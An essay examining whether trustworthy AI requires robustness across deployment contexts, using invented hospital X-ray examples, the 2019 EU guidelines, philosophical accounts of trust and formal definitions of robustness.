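# Whether an AI model must stay robust across its deployment context to be trustworthy

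## The claim and the argument for it

Developers test an AI model in one setting, and other people then use it in many others. A common view in AI ethics and policy holds that a model deserves trust only if it keeps performing well across the conditions in which people use it. Engineers call this robustness. The view can be interpreted in more than one way, and a model can meet the standard under one interpretation but not another.

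In an invented example, a teaching hospital called Eastmoor has a model that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Staff test it on 2,000 X-rays from the hospital's own archive, and it gets 94% right. Westlea, a smaller hospital in the same region, sees the result and buys the same model, with no changes to the program. At Westlea the model gets only 81% right, and both hospitals regard 90% as the minimum they can accept. Half of Westlea's X-rays come from the kind of fixed machine that Eastmoor uses, and the model gets 91% of those right. The other half come from portable machines that staff wheel to patients too ill to move, and the model gets 71% of those right.

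The *model* here is the trained program alone, which takes in an image and outputs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The *system* includes the model, the software around it, the safeguards, the radiologists who read the output and the rules on when they may overrule it. The *deployment context* is the people, places, inputs, tools, tasks and time period involved in using the system. Westlea's context differs from Eastmoor's in its machines and patients, and probably also in who reads the output overnight.

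A *distribution* is how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, turns up in a given setting. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution on which developers trained or tested a model and the one in which it is used. For example, half of Westlea's X-rays come from portable machines, but none in Eastmoor's test did. Westlea's score follows from its mix of images: (0.5 × 91) + (0.5 × 71) = 81. *Causality matters in medical imaging* writes the image as X and the correct answer as Y. A shift occurs when the training distribution, P_tr(X, Y), differs from the test distribution, P_te(X, Y), because of outside factors such as different groups of patients or different ways of taking the image. The same comparison can be made between a test and later use. Medical researchers often call this "dataset shift", which *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning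 biomarkers* describes as a mismatch between the individuals behind the data and the population that should benefit.

### The European guidelines of 2019

The best-known form of the claim comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body of 52 people from research, business and civil society that the European Commission set up in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that it released a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments during six weeks of open consultation. The final text came out in April 2019 as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). It requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers the social environment as well as the technology.

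Pratesi and Straccia, in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the statement that each component of trustworthy AI is "necessary but not sufficient". A system that isn't robust therefore isn't trustworthy, even if it is lawful and well meant. A robust system can still fail on the other two components.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published four months before the final version, had only two components, an "ethical purpose" and being "technically robust and reliable". It justified the technical one by saying that people with good intentions can still do harm if they have not mastered the technology. The final version separated law from ethics and removed "reliable" from the top-level components. Reliability (how often a model performs as required under stated conditions)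 remained one level down, in a requirement called "technical robustness and safety", along with accuracy, reproducibility, resilience to attack and a fallback plan.

The guidelines thus use "robust" more broadly than engineers do. In engineering, it means roughly that performance changes little when conditions change within a stated range. A fallback plan limits the harm when a change of machines makes a model's readings worse, but it doesn't keep the readings steady. So the guidelines give less support than they seem to for the claim that a *model*, taken alone, must perform steadily.

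The guidelines also require technical robustness only "as appropriate in a given context", a qualifier that people who cite them tend to leave out. The context includes, for example, the field of application and the phase of the life cycle. The draft made a similar point by contrasting a system that recommends songs with one that recommends a critical medical treatment, and it recommended a tailored approach. But the three components must hold throughout the system's life cycle, so one good test at the start is not enough. The guidelines do not specify who decides what is appropriate, and since they are voluntary, a company could adopt them without ever settling that question.

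*CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares AI to a bridge and argues that nobody could call a bridge trustworthy unless it were reliable, resilient to attack and safe for the people on it. That seems right, but it does not establish the strongest form of the claim. Engineers design a bridge for certain loads and winds, and people can trust a footbridge even though a tank would break it.

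The three-part formula spread nonetheless. The European Commission says the group's work largely inspired its February 2020 White Paper on AI. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), which comments on a draft code for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, cites the formula as a European benchmark. In philosophy, Hornischer (2026) refers to the expert group in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, then says he only needs to assume that trustworthiness "plausibly implies" robustness. This is a fair starting point for a paper about the limits of robustness, but it does not defend the implication.

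### The argument in four steps

The implication can be spelled out like this:

1. A system is trustworthy for a task only if reliance on it for that task is warranted, meaning that people have good grounds to rely on it.
2. Reliance is warranted only if the system performs well enough in the conditions in which people rely on it.
3. Those conditions differ from the conditions of the test, and they keep changing.
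4. So a trustworthy system must keep its performance across those conditions.

Step 1 ties trustworthiness to a task, which fits how several computer scientists now treat trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that trusting an AI model always means trusting that some contract will hold, where a contract is a stated or unstated expectation about what the model will do. They separate warranted from unwarranted trust because a user can trust a model without being able to anticipate how it will behave, as Westlea's doctors did in their first week.

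Many philosophers object that trust is more than reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, for example, but do not feel betrayed when it stops. This objection does not refute step 1, because "only if" makes warranted reliance a necessary condition, and trust may also require goodwill or honesty. To refute the step, an objector has to show either that trust is possible without reliance or that a program is the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy.

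The problem with step 2 is the phrase "well enough". Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that does well on samples like those in its training set and badly on samples with features that were rare there, although the contract looks the same in both cases. They conclude that every contract includes its context. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives a reason not to include every possible context. If one assumes nothing about how the new data will differ from the old, performance on the new data can be arbitrarily poor, and learning from the training set is arguably pointless. No amount of training data could therefore guarantee good performance under every change. Step 2 needs a *range of changes* over which the performance has to hold and a *tolerance*, the loss that users can still accept. The invented hospitals have set a floor of 90, so Eastmoor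 can tolerate a loss of four points from its score of 94, but neither hospital has specified the range of changes.

Average accuracy also doesn't show where a model's errors fall, which matters for deciding when to rely on it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that it is right more often about some groups of people than about others. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a user who knows this pattern now has grounds to rely on it for the groups it gets right more often. Westlea could do something similar, since its doctors can see at a glance which machine took an X-ray.

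Westlea's buyers had read an honest report of a score of 94. If good grounds depend on the evidence people hold, the buyers' reliance may have been warranted on the day they signed, at least if they had no reason to think that their machines would matter. Step 2 rules this out, because it makes warrant depend on how the system in fact performs. Anyone who thinks that a good record is enough for trust will want to reject this step.

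Step 3 is a factual claim, and examples are easy to find. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models which are highly accurate under training conditions often fail unexpectedly in real use. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports a real case similar to the Westlea one, in which a system's F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital. (F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are right with the share of true cases it catches.) Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4 per cent of the training set and 27.9 per cent of the cases at the hospital. The drop may overstate how much worse the system performed, because F1 tends to fall when abnormal cases become rarer even if the model reads each image as well as before, and the radiologists whose readings served as the standard may have had clinical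 information that the system lacked.

Conditions also change where a model is already deployed. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of prediction models that had learned from older diagnosis codes and did worse from 2020 onwards, when the coronavirus pandemic brought new codes.

It is less clear how much worse models generally perform, and step 3 can be challenged on this point. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81 per cent were less accurate on external data. Only about a quarter lost 0.1 or more on AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A loss of 0.03 could make a model unfit for one use and be trivial in another. The review supports the claim that conditions differ in ways that affect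 accuracy, but it does not show that accuracy usually falls below what users need. The argument depends on that if it is to count against many real systems.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support. The premises require only that a model perform well enough in each condition of use, but "keep its performance" suggests that its performance must not fall. If the minimum acceptable score is 90, a model that scores 99 at one hospital and 91 at another is still good enough at both. A model that scores 60 everywhere is perfectly robust but performs too poorly to be useful.

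The larger gap is between the system and the model. All four steps are about a system, and a system can perform well even if its model does not. Suppose Westlea has the model read only images from fixed machines and has a radiologist read the rest. The model scores 91 on the images it still reads. It is no more robust than before, but Westlea has removed the condition under which it failed. Concluding that the model must hold up, and not just the system, requires an extra premise, that no check or limit on use makes up for the model's weakness. That premise is true of only some systems. It also matters whether staff keep to the limit on a busy night, when the radiologist has forty images waiting and could run the model with one click.

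### Three readings of the claim

People who say that a trustworthy model must be robust may mean any of three things. On the *unrestricted reading*, the model must be robust to every change of input or setting. On the *context-bound reading*, it must be robust to the changes that can reasonably be expected in its use. On the *local reading*, it need only perform well where and when people are using it.

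The invented hospitals show how much these differ. Suppose that the ordinary events of a hospital year, such as a winter influenza wave or a change of staff, never take the model below 90 on images from fixed machines at either hospital. The verdicts are then as follows.

| Use of the model | Unrestricted | Context-bound | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmoor, with no plan to buy portable machines | Not trustworthy | Trustworthy | Trustworthy |
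| Eastmoor, with portable machines due in spring | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Trustworthy until spring |
| Westlea, all X-rays | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| Westlea, fixed machines only, with a limit that staff keep to | Not trustworthy | Trustworthy | Trustworthy |

Under the unrestricted reading, the model is untrustworthy even if Eastmoor never owns a portable machine, because of failures that would never affect an Eastmoor patient. The four steps don't support this conclusion, since they cover only the conditions in which people rely on a system. A defender of the unrestricted reading would have to add that nobody can tell in advance which conditions those will be. That is sometimes true, particularly of systems that the public can use for anything, but it is hard to believe of an X-ray reader in one department.

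The choice between the other two readings depends largely on how long a decision to rely on the model lasts. Hospitals make long commitments when they buy software. One that signs a five-year contract and rearranges its night shifts around the model is already relying on how it will perform next year, including on portable machines. For commitments of that kind, the argument favours the context-bound reading. The local reading would be enough if Eastmoor's staff could test the model afresh every morning and drop it without loss, because they would then need only good performance that day.

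That reading also has a weakness, which is the phrase "reasonably be expected". A seller could label the model "for fixed machines only" and so exclude Westlea's portable machines from the range of changes. The same program would then pass instead of fail, though no patient would get a better diagnosis. If the seller knows that half of Westlea's X-rays come from portable machines, and that nothing in the software stops staff from feeding them in, it is hard to see why the label should determine what the seller could expect.

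## What trustworthiness asks of an AI system

The first step of the argument is that a system is trustworthy for a task only if people have good grounds to rely on it. Testing that step requires an account of trust, and philosophers have developed theirs mainly with people in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would say that people can trust an institution or a robot only if that trust shares important features with trust between people.

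### Trusting and relying

Much of the debate goes back to 1986, when Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. She answered that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, while merely relying on them may mean depending on their habits, fear or self-interest. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. In another example, shoppers lose their trust when they learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in the local shop, though they may have to keep buying there and may rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

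On this account, trust is a special kind of reliance, which supports step 1. But goodwill alone is not enough for trust. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier describes the belief involved as a belief in the other's goodwill and competence.

Baier also gave trust a three-part form, "A trusts B with valued thing C". Versions vary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* point out, and many writers prefer "A trusts B to do X". Either way, the statement is incomplete until someone specifies the task. Baier argues that a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however kind her motives, because nobody entrusted her with decorating it. By the same reasoning, nobody would call her untrustworthy for being unable to fly a plane, so this account doesn't support the unrestricted reading.

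But people rarely spell out everything a task includes. One of Baier's readers suggested that a child sent to post a letter at the corner has no discretion. Baier replied that life is full of surprises, and that in Washington on Inauguration Day officials had sealed the mailboxes as a security precaution. The parent presumably hopes the child will do something sensible then too, though neither of them anticipated sealed mailboxes. Buyers of an X-ray reader are in a similar position, since no contract lists every odd image a hospital produces.

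Step 1 needs revising, because a system can deserve trust even when people lack good grounds to trust it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) imagine a joker who surrounds a perfectly trustworthy person with misleading evidence that she is untrustworthy. Nobody ought to trust her on that evidence, but she still deserves trust. The same could happen to software. If a competitor forged a report that the X-ray model fails at Eastmoor, the staff would lose their good grounds for relying on it, even though it still scored 94.

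The step holds if "warranted" depends, as in step 2, on how the system would actually perform. The two steps then combine into one claim, that a system is trustworthy for a task only if it would perform well enough in the conditions in which people rely on it. Whether people can identify such systems is a separate question.

### How far competence has to reach

Katherine Hawley's *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019) drops the requirement of goodwill, which makes her account easier to apply to programs. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) summarises her view as saying that a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments. Such a person must be diligent in keeping existing commitments and cautious about taking on new ones, because her commitments must not exceed her competence.

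On this view, the X-ray model must be robust in exactly the conditions that the commitment covers. If the seller promised that it can read chest X-rays, it must work on images from the portable machines at Westlea, but not if the promise was limited to images from fixed machines. If the seller promised only that the model works at Eastmoor this month, this view would require no more robustness than the local reading does.

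Programs don't make promises, so a model's commitments must have some other source. Simion and Kelp consider the designer's intentions but argue that these are too easy to satisfy. They imagine a cancer-detection program designed in a way that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its design calls for, yet it is plainly less trustworthy than a program that finds those tumours. Hawley holds that people take on further commitments by entering a role. Simion and Kelp reply that this can't explain a program's commitments, because a general kind such as "cancer-detection program" has no design plan that could supply them.

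This objection works well against the idea that the program itself has commitments, but it is much weaker if the commitments belong to the seller. A company that sells cancer detectors to hospitals has taken on a role, and its buyers can expect the product to find common tumours.

Simion and Kelp raise another objection with the example of a self-driving car that never commits to driving anyone anywhere. The car breaks no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy AI. A seller can therefore narrow a promise to avoid breaking it, but if the promise becomes too narrow, nobody could rely on the product.

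Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe contracts that work in much the same way. They call a model trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can maintain that contract, so a trustworthy model must be robust across whatever range the contract covers. Because a contract can be unstated, a seller cannot narrow that range just by changing the label. It is hard to decide which unstated expectations count when the buyer and the seller had different ones.

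Karen Jones puts more weight on communication. In a passage quoted in *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020), she describes trust as including confidence in another person's goodwill and competence within the domain of their dealings. Her later work adds that a fully trustworthy person signals what others can count on her for. Baier had similarly suggested that, for trust to be proper, the trusted person should have had some chance to warn the person trusting them if the trust was unacceptable.

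On Jones's view, a model need not be robust on portable images if it signals, for instance by declining to answer, that nobody should count on it there. But the signal must then be robust over everything that staff are likely to feed in, which is a wider range than the one over which the diagnoses have to be good. If the model reported 95% confidence on every image while getting 71% of the portable ones right, it would mislead doctors in the cases where they need a warning.

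Simion and Kelp's own account gives the seller less leeway than Hawley's. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and hold that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. A *design function* comes from what the designers intended. An *etiological function* comes from a history of success. Knives have the function of cutting partly because earlier knives cut, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. Where the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes precedence. The program that misses simple tumours is therefore untrustworthy even though it works as its designers intended, because programs of its kind have stayed in use by finding tumours.

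This account implies that a trustworthy AI system must be robust across what Simion and Kelp call normal conditions. In their later paper, Kelp and Simion explain that a thing with a function ought to fulfil it when it is working normally in normal conditions. A satnav that nobody has installed in a car does not breach an obligation by failing to guide anyone. This requirement comes close to the context-bound reading. It also goes beyond the local reading, because a disposition concerns what a system would do throughout its normal conditions, and a system that performed well for a month at Eastmoor may have done so only because the month was easy.

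The weak point is the word "normal", because what counts as normal depends on a history of use. Hearts have a very long history, but hospitals began using X-ray models only recently. If hospitals kept buying these models because they could read images from any machine, then images from portable machines belong to the normal conditions, even if the label says "for fixed machines only". A model for a new task has no such history, so only its design function is left, and the seller's description again sets the range.

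The account also allows for degrees of trustworthiness, and the threshold for calling something trustworthy depends on who is speaking and why. In Simion and Kelp's example, the patients of a physician, Ann, and the stakeholders in her hospital may have different duties in mind when they call her trustworthy. Similarly, Westlea's night staff might care most about the sickest patients and its managers about the overall score, so they could disagree about whether the X-ray model is trustworthy without either being mistaken.

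### Whether AI can be trusted at all

Ryan rejects the idea of trustworthy AI. He distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting people means predicting that they will do what one needs. The affective account adds that they must act out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that they must act out of commitment to the relationship. All three involve confidence in the other party, belief in its competence and some vulnerability to what it does. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions.

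But Ryan argues that the rational account describes only reliance. In an example he takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but if they know his motive, he can only disappoint them, not betray them. Ryan thinks AI, like a computer that won't start or a lift that is out of order, can also only disappoint us, because it has no feelings from which to act with goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible. He also warns that calling a self-driving car trustworthy makes it easier to blame the car for a crash caused by a fault in its decision-making, when the manufacturer should answer for it. Ryan would speak of "reliable AI" and ask for trustworthiness from the organisations and people that use AI.

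Other philosophers also see trust as directed at the people around the technology. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes engineers as people who "stand behind" the artefacts on which others rely directly. Song, in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), requires the technology to be reliable and the other agents involved to be trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion use an example of Hawley's to defend the view that people can trust AI. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will do so tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them any sandwiches, so they would have no right to feel betrayed if he stopped. On this view, trust differs from reliance because it involves an expectation about what someone *ought* to do. AI systems have functions, so there are things they ought to do. People can therefore have this kind of expectation of them, and in that sense an AI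 system could betray someone. Kelp and Simion add that people often speak of trusting their cars, and that anyone who denies that they can trust a car has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken.

The sandwich case shows that trust involves more than prediction, but it is weaker evidence that a machine can be at fault. A driver whose new brakes fail can rightly complain, but she will complain to the manufacturer. Ordinary speech is also weak evidence, since people say they trust a rope. Kelp and Simion also argue that some AI systems now diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and that patients may refuse to rely on systems they don't trust. This is a good reason to want people to have confidence in accurate systems, but it does not settle what kind of confidence that is.

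Who is right makes little difference to the argument about robustness. If Ryan is, "trustworthy" can be replaced with "fit to be relied on". The repaired first step is then that a system is fit to be relied on for a task only if it would perform well enough in the conditions where people rely on it. This is harder to dispute than the original, and the other steps don't change. Ryan himself regards the competence of AI as a matter of "technological robustness". His own substitute, "reliable", is less suitable because he follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in holding that people judge reliability by past performance. By that standard, the X-ray model would have counted as reliable when Westlea bought it, because its past performance was excellent.

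A company can be trustworthy and sell a fragile model, as long as it finds out where the model fails and tells its customers. If only people and organisations can deserve trust, then a trustworthy seller must be honest and careful about robustness, but its product need not be robust. The demand for robustness applies to whatever people rely on to get the task done.

### The model, the system and the institution

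In a well-known case against looking for such properties in the model, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying the context of use. For example, a phishing email, which tricks people into opening something harmful, may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the language model never receives. The only way to make the model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing. The model also lacks the context to identify whether a question comes from a student's homework. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

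This argument depends on the model lacking information it needs. At Westlea, the model has that information, because its input is the image from the portable machine, which a radiologist can read. Consistent with this difference, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their claim mainly concerns misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and to adversarial inputs, which people craft to make a model fail. They think studying the models makes sense when the harm comes from people relying too much on flawed models for legal or medical advice. So their argument leaves open whether robustness can be a property of a model, but it suggests that the acceptable loss of performance depends on the context. Whether 91% is good enough can't be determined from the X-ray model alone, since it depends on who checks the result and what happens to a patient whose pneumonia goes unnoticed.

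Cullen (2024) replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objecting to blanket statements on either side. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment context. The best reason to look at the model is that some of its weaknesses carry over into every system that people build on it.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a weakness of this kind. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, using images of infected patients from one public collection and uninfected patients from another. The model does extremely well in tests, partly because the two collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh, who argues that trusting a model's outputs requires being in a position to know that they are correct, compares the model to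 a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. People who read the clock are unlucky in their surroundings, whereas the model's dependence on luck is part of how it arrives at its answers, so any hospital that installs the model inherits that dependence.

Grote and colleagues report a taxonomy that makes a similar distinction. Some threats to robustness are changes in the data distribution, which may come from background conditions or from people's use of the model. Others come from peculiarities in how models learn, such as reliance on shortcuts like the space above the shoulders. Retraining might remove a shortcut, but it can't prevent later changes in the distribution, such as those that occur when a hospital buys new machines.

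A radiologist who reads every image independently may catch the errors that a shortcut causes. But each hospital would have to discover the problem and pay for its own check, whereas repairing the model once would help all of them.

A steady model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Grote and colleagues point out that the people who use a model's predictions usually have other evidence and their own view. Standard ways of testing a model cannot show whether it makes clinicians' decisions more reliable, they say, so researchers would ideally run randomised trials. A system can also be unsound even if each of its parts is sound. Kelp and Simion object to Song's proposal on these grounds, arguing that a network can inflict systemic injustice on a group even if every machine in it is reliable and everyone involved means well.

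Fitness to be relied on is therefore a property of the system. The argument supports the context-bound reading for systems, and extends to a model only when nothing else makes up for the model's failures. The institution also has its own obligations, such as finding those failures.

### Robustness in pursuit of the wrong aim

A system can be robust and perform well without deserving its users' trust. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that their account extends easily beyond cases such as cancer diagnosis. One of his examples is YouTube's recommender system, which picks videos that will keep people watching. Suppose it does this very well in every country, on every device and at every hour, and widely promotes conspiracy theories in the process. It would be robust by the measure it optimises, but Carter thinks that something that widely promotes conspiracy theories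 is not trustworthy at all.

Kelp and Simion accept the awkward consequence. They reply that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, even though what he does is abhorrent. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

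Baier's three-part form helps here because it specifies who is trusting the system, and with what. The company entrusts the recommender with viewing time and gets what it wants. A viewer might entrust it with providing a fair picture of the news, which it was never built to do. The same program can therefore be fit for the company's reliance but not for the viewer's. Greater robustness would not help the viewer and might make things worse, since the recommender would keep promoting conspiracy theories in conditions that might otherwise have disrupted it.

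A wrong aim is harder to notice when its results look right. Vandenburgh mentions an algorithm designed to maximise a hospital's profit that happens to give trustworthy diagnoses. Patients could rely on it as long as the most profitable diagnosis was also the correct one. If an insurer began paying more for pneumonia treatment, the algorithm might start diagnosing pneumonia in patients with healthy lungs. It would be maximising profit as steadily as before, and no test of its accuracy under the old payment rates would have revealed the problem.

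## What robustness is, and whether a model can have it on every input

Whether YouTube's recommender is robust depends on what should stay the same. It might hold viewers' attention equally well in every country while the quality of the news it promotes varies widely. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies details like this.

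On one definition, robustness is the relative stability of a *target* under interventions on a *modifier*. The target is what should stay steady, such as a model's accuracy in use. The modifier is what changes, such as the deployment distribution. A complete claim also needs a range of changes, called the domain, and a tolerance. "The X-ray model is robust" specifies none of these. A complete claim would be "The X-ray model's accuracy falls by no more than three percentage points when the share of portable images rises from zero to a tenth."

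In symbols, let T be the target, M the modifier, D the range of changes and α the tolerance. T is robust to M if, for every m in D,

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, rather than observing that it already equals m. It is enough that the target would stay within the tolerance if someone made this change, even if nobody ever does.

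Robustness is trivial when the modifier cannot affect the target. For example, an X-ray model is perfectly robust to the colour of the hospital's front door. Robustness is only interesting when the modifier can affect the target but certain changes to the modifier don't do much harm.

Robustness can also be a defect. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. Freiesleben and Grote cite a finding that these highlights can change little when the specifics of the model they are meant to explain change, which is a reason to distrust them.

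Later work has kept the main parts of the definition. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) adapts it for practical assessment, defining robustness by what has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand, with a tolerance that depends on the deployment context. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) similarly defines it as performance staying within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to the input. Neither definition mentions robustness to every possible change.

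### Three models compared

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between three models. It has tested each model at one site and then at three others, and it will tolerate a loss of 3 percentage points.

| Model | Test site | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Largest loss | Average at sites 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | 89% | 91% | 3 points | 90% |
| B | 97% | 96% | 80% | 96% | 17 points | 90.7% |
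| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60% |

Model A is robust over these sites, unlike model B, which has a higher average. Model C is the most robust but is useless.

Choosing between A and B is harder than it looks from their labels. If each new site sends 100 patients, B gets 272 of the 300 right and A gets 270, so a manager who cares only about the total would buy B. But B gets 20 patients wrong at site 2 and A gets 11 wrong, so the patients there would be better off with A. On the local reading, B is better for anyone who works at site 1 or 3 and plans to stay there.

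Freiesleben and Grote say that robustness is relative to a model's initial performance, and that analysing it makes sense only once the model performs well enough under its original conditions. Model C doesn't, but it still satisfies the formula because the formula leaves out this sensible requirement.

An absolute standard excludes C directly. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), a work on signal processing and wireless engineering, requires a measure of poor performance to stay below a threshold in every condition on a list. The measure might be a radar's error in locating a target, and the conditions might be the places where someone could install the radar. The measure must also change only gradually as the conditions change. If the hospital group accepts an error rate of at most 12%, A passes everywhere, B fails at site 2 and C fails everywhere.

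This standard is closer to the argument for robustness, whose second step requires only that a system perform "well enough". The relative and absolute standards can also give different results for good models. With the floor of 90 that Eastmoor and Westlea use, model A fails the absolute standard at site 2, where it scores 89, but meets the relative standard because it has stayed within its tolerance.

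Another problem is that a distance counts gains as well as losses. A model that scored 85 in its test and 95 at a new site would exceed a tolerance of three points, even though it improved. Counting only losses fixes this but makes the result depend on where the model was first tested. If B's developers had first tested it at site 2, where it scored 80, its score would not have fallen at any other site, so it would have counted as robust. A buyer told that a model is "robust to within three points" therefore also needs to know its original test score.

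### Neighbouring concepts

Generalisation usually means doing well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Model B does this very well, at 97%, but still fails at site 2. Some researchers use "out-of-distribution generalisation" when the new data come from a different distribution. Freiesleben and Grote prefer "robustness" because "out-of-distribution generalisation" doesn't specify which distributions the model should handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

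Reliability always refers to stated conditions, so B can be highly reliable at the test site and much less reliable at site 2. Robustness concerns the difference between the two. Others use the word more broadly. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, calculate a reliability score by averaging five properties:

- accuracy on data like the training data
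- robustness to distribution shift
- robustness to deliberate manipulation of the input
- calibration, or how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty
- the ability to flag inputs that it was not built to handle.

They evaluated more than 500 models and found that the five properties were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to certain datasets. So a buyer can't infer robustness from a good accuracy score. The average is also risky to use alone, because a model with 0.95 on four properties and 0.2 on robustness to shift would still average 0.8.

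Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data, as when a model that learned from adults under 60 reads the X-ray of an 85-year-old. It is possible only if the link between input and correct answer stays the same. Robustness also covers cases in which that link changes. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that predicts Covid-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated, and a dry cough and loss of smell had become less typical symptoms.

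Uncertainty is the concept closest to robustness. To estimate how well a model will do, an analyst weights each possible condition by how likely it is. Robustness instead requires the model to do well enough under every condition in the range, however unlikely. Suppose site 2 sends only a tenth of the group's patients and the other two sites share the rest equally. B's expected accuracy is then 94.4% and A's is about 90.4%, but B still isn't robust. Freiesleben and Grote think that robustness is more useful for judging a model as a whole and uncertainty for deciding how much weight to give a single prediction. They also point out that the weighted estimate isn't available when nobody knows how likely each deployment distribution is.

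### Why accuracy cannot survive every change

If robustness means staying accurate, no useful model can be robust in the unrestricted sense. Freiesleben and Grote say that it generally makes little sense to speak of robustness to every possible change, because any model's performance drops on some deployment distribution. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, results on the limits of learning methods.

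Model A gets 8 of every 100 X-rays wrong at its test site, so it would score zero on a distribution made up only of X-rays like those eight. A model that never made a mistake would have no such distribution, unless the correct answers could change too. It would then score zero in a setting where every answer was reversed.

No hospital treats only the patients whose X-rays a model misreads, as a defender might object. But that objection limits the range to what a hospital might plausibly encounter, which is the context-bound reading.

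A more modest version of robustness on every input requires only that small changes to an input never alter the model's output. This is a natural response to attacks such as putting a small sticker on a stop sign so that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. Engineers call a model *locally robust* at an input if its output stays the same for all inputs within a fixed distance of that input, and *globally robust* if this holds at every input. Hornischer shows that no model can meet this demand either, except models of no interest.

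### A chain of small steps

His simplest theorem assumes that the inputs form a connected space, meaning that continuous changes can turn any realistic image into any other without passing through an unrealistic one. It also assumes that a type of verdict, such as "pneumonia", is trustworthy only if, wherever the model gives it, it survives any change to the input smaller than some fixed size. It follows that the model gives a trustworthy verdict on all inputs or on none.

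The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the model gives the trustworthy verdict "pneumonia" on one image and not on another.
2. Because the space is connected, a continuous path joins the two images. Cut the path into pieces, each shorter than the fixed size. This produces a finite chain of images in which each differs only slightly from the next.
3. The verdict on the first image must survive a change this small, so the second image also gets "pneumonia".
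4. That verdict must survive a small change too, so the third image gets "pneumonia", and so on along the chain.
5. The last image therefore gets "pneumonia", which contradicts the starting assumption.

For example, suppose each input is a single number from 0 to 1 for how cloudy a patient's lungs look, and the model's verdict is "pneumonia" above 0.5 and "no pneumonia" at 0.5 or below. A verdict is robust if no change to the input smaller than 0.1 would alter it. The inputs 0.10, 0.19, 0.28, 0.37, 0.46 and 0.55 are spaced 0.09 apart, so if the verdict at each were robust, all six would get the same verdict as 0.10, "no pneumonia". But the model's verdict at 0.55 is "pneumonia", so its verdict at 0.46 is not robust.

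The argument still holds with a smaller step, though the chain is longer and the model fails to be robust on fewer inputs. With a step of 0.1, it isn't robust on inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the line. With a step of 0.01, that falls to a fiftieth. The theorem rules out a model that is robust on every input, but not one that is robust on nearly all of them.

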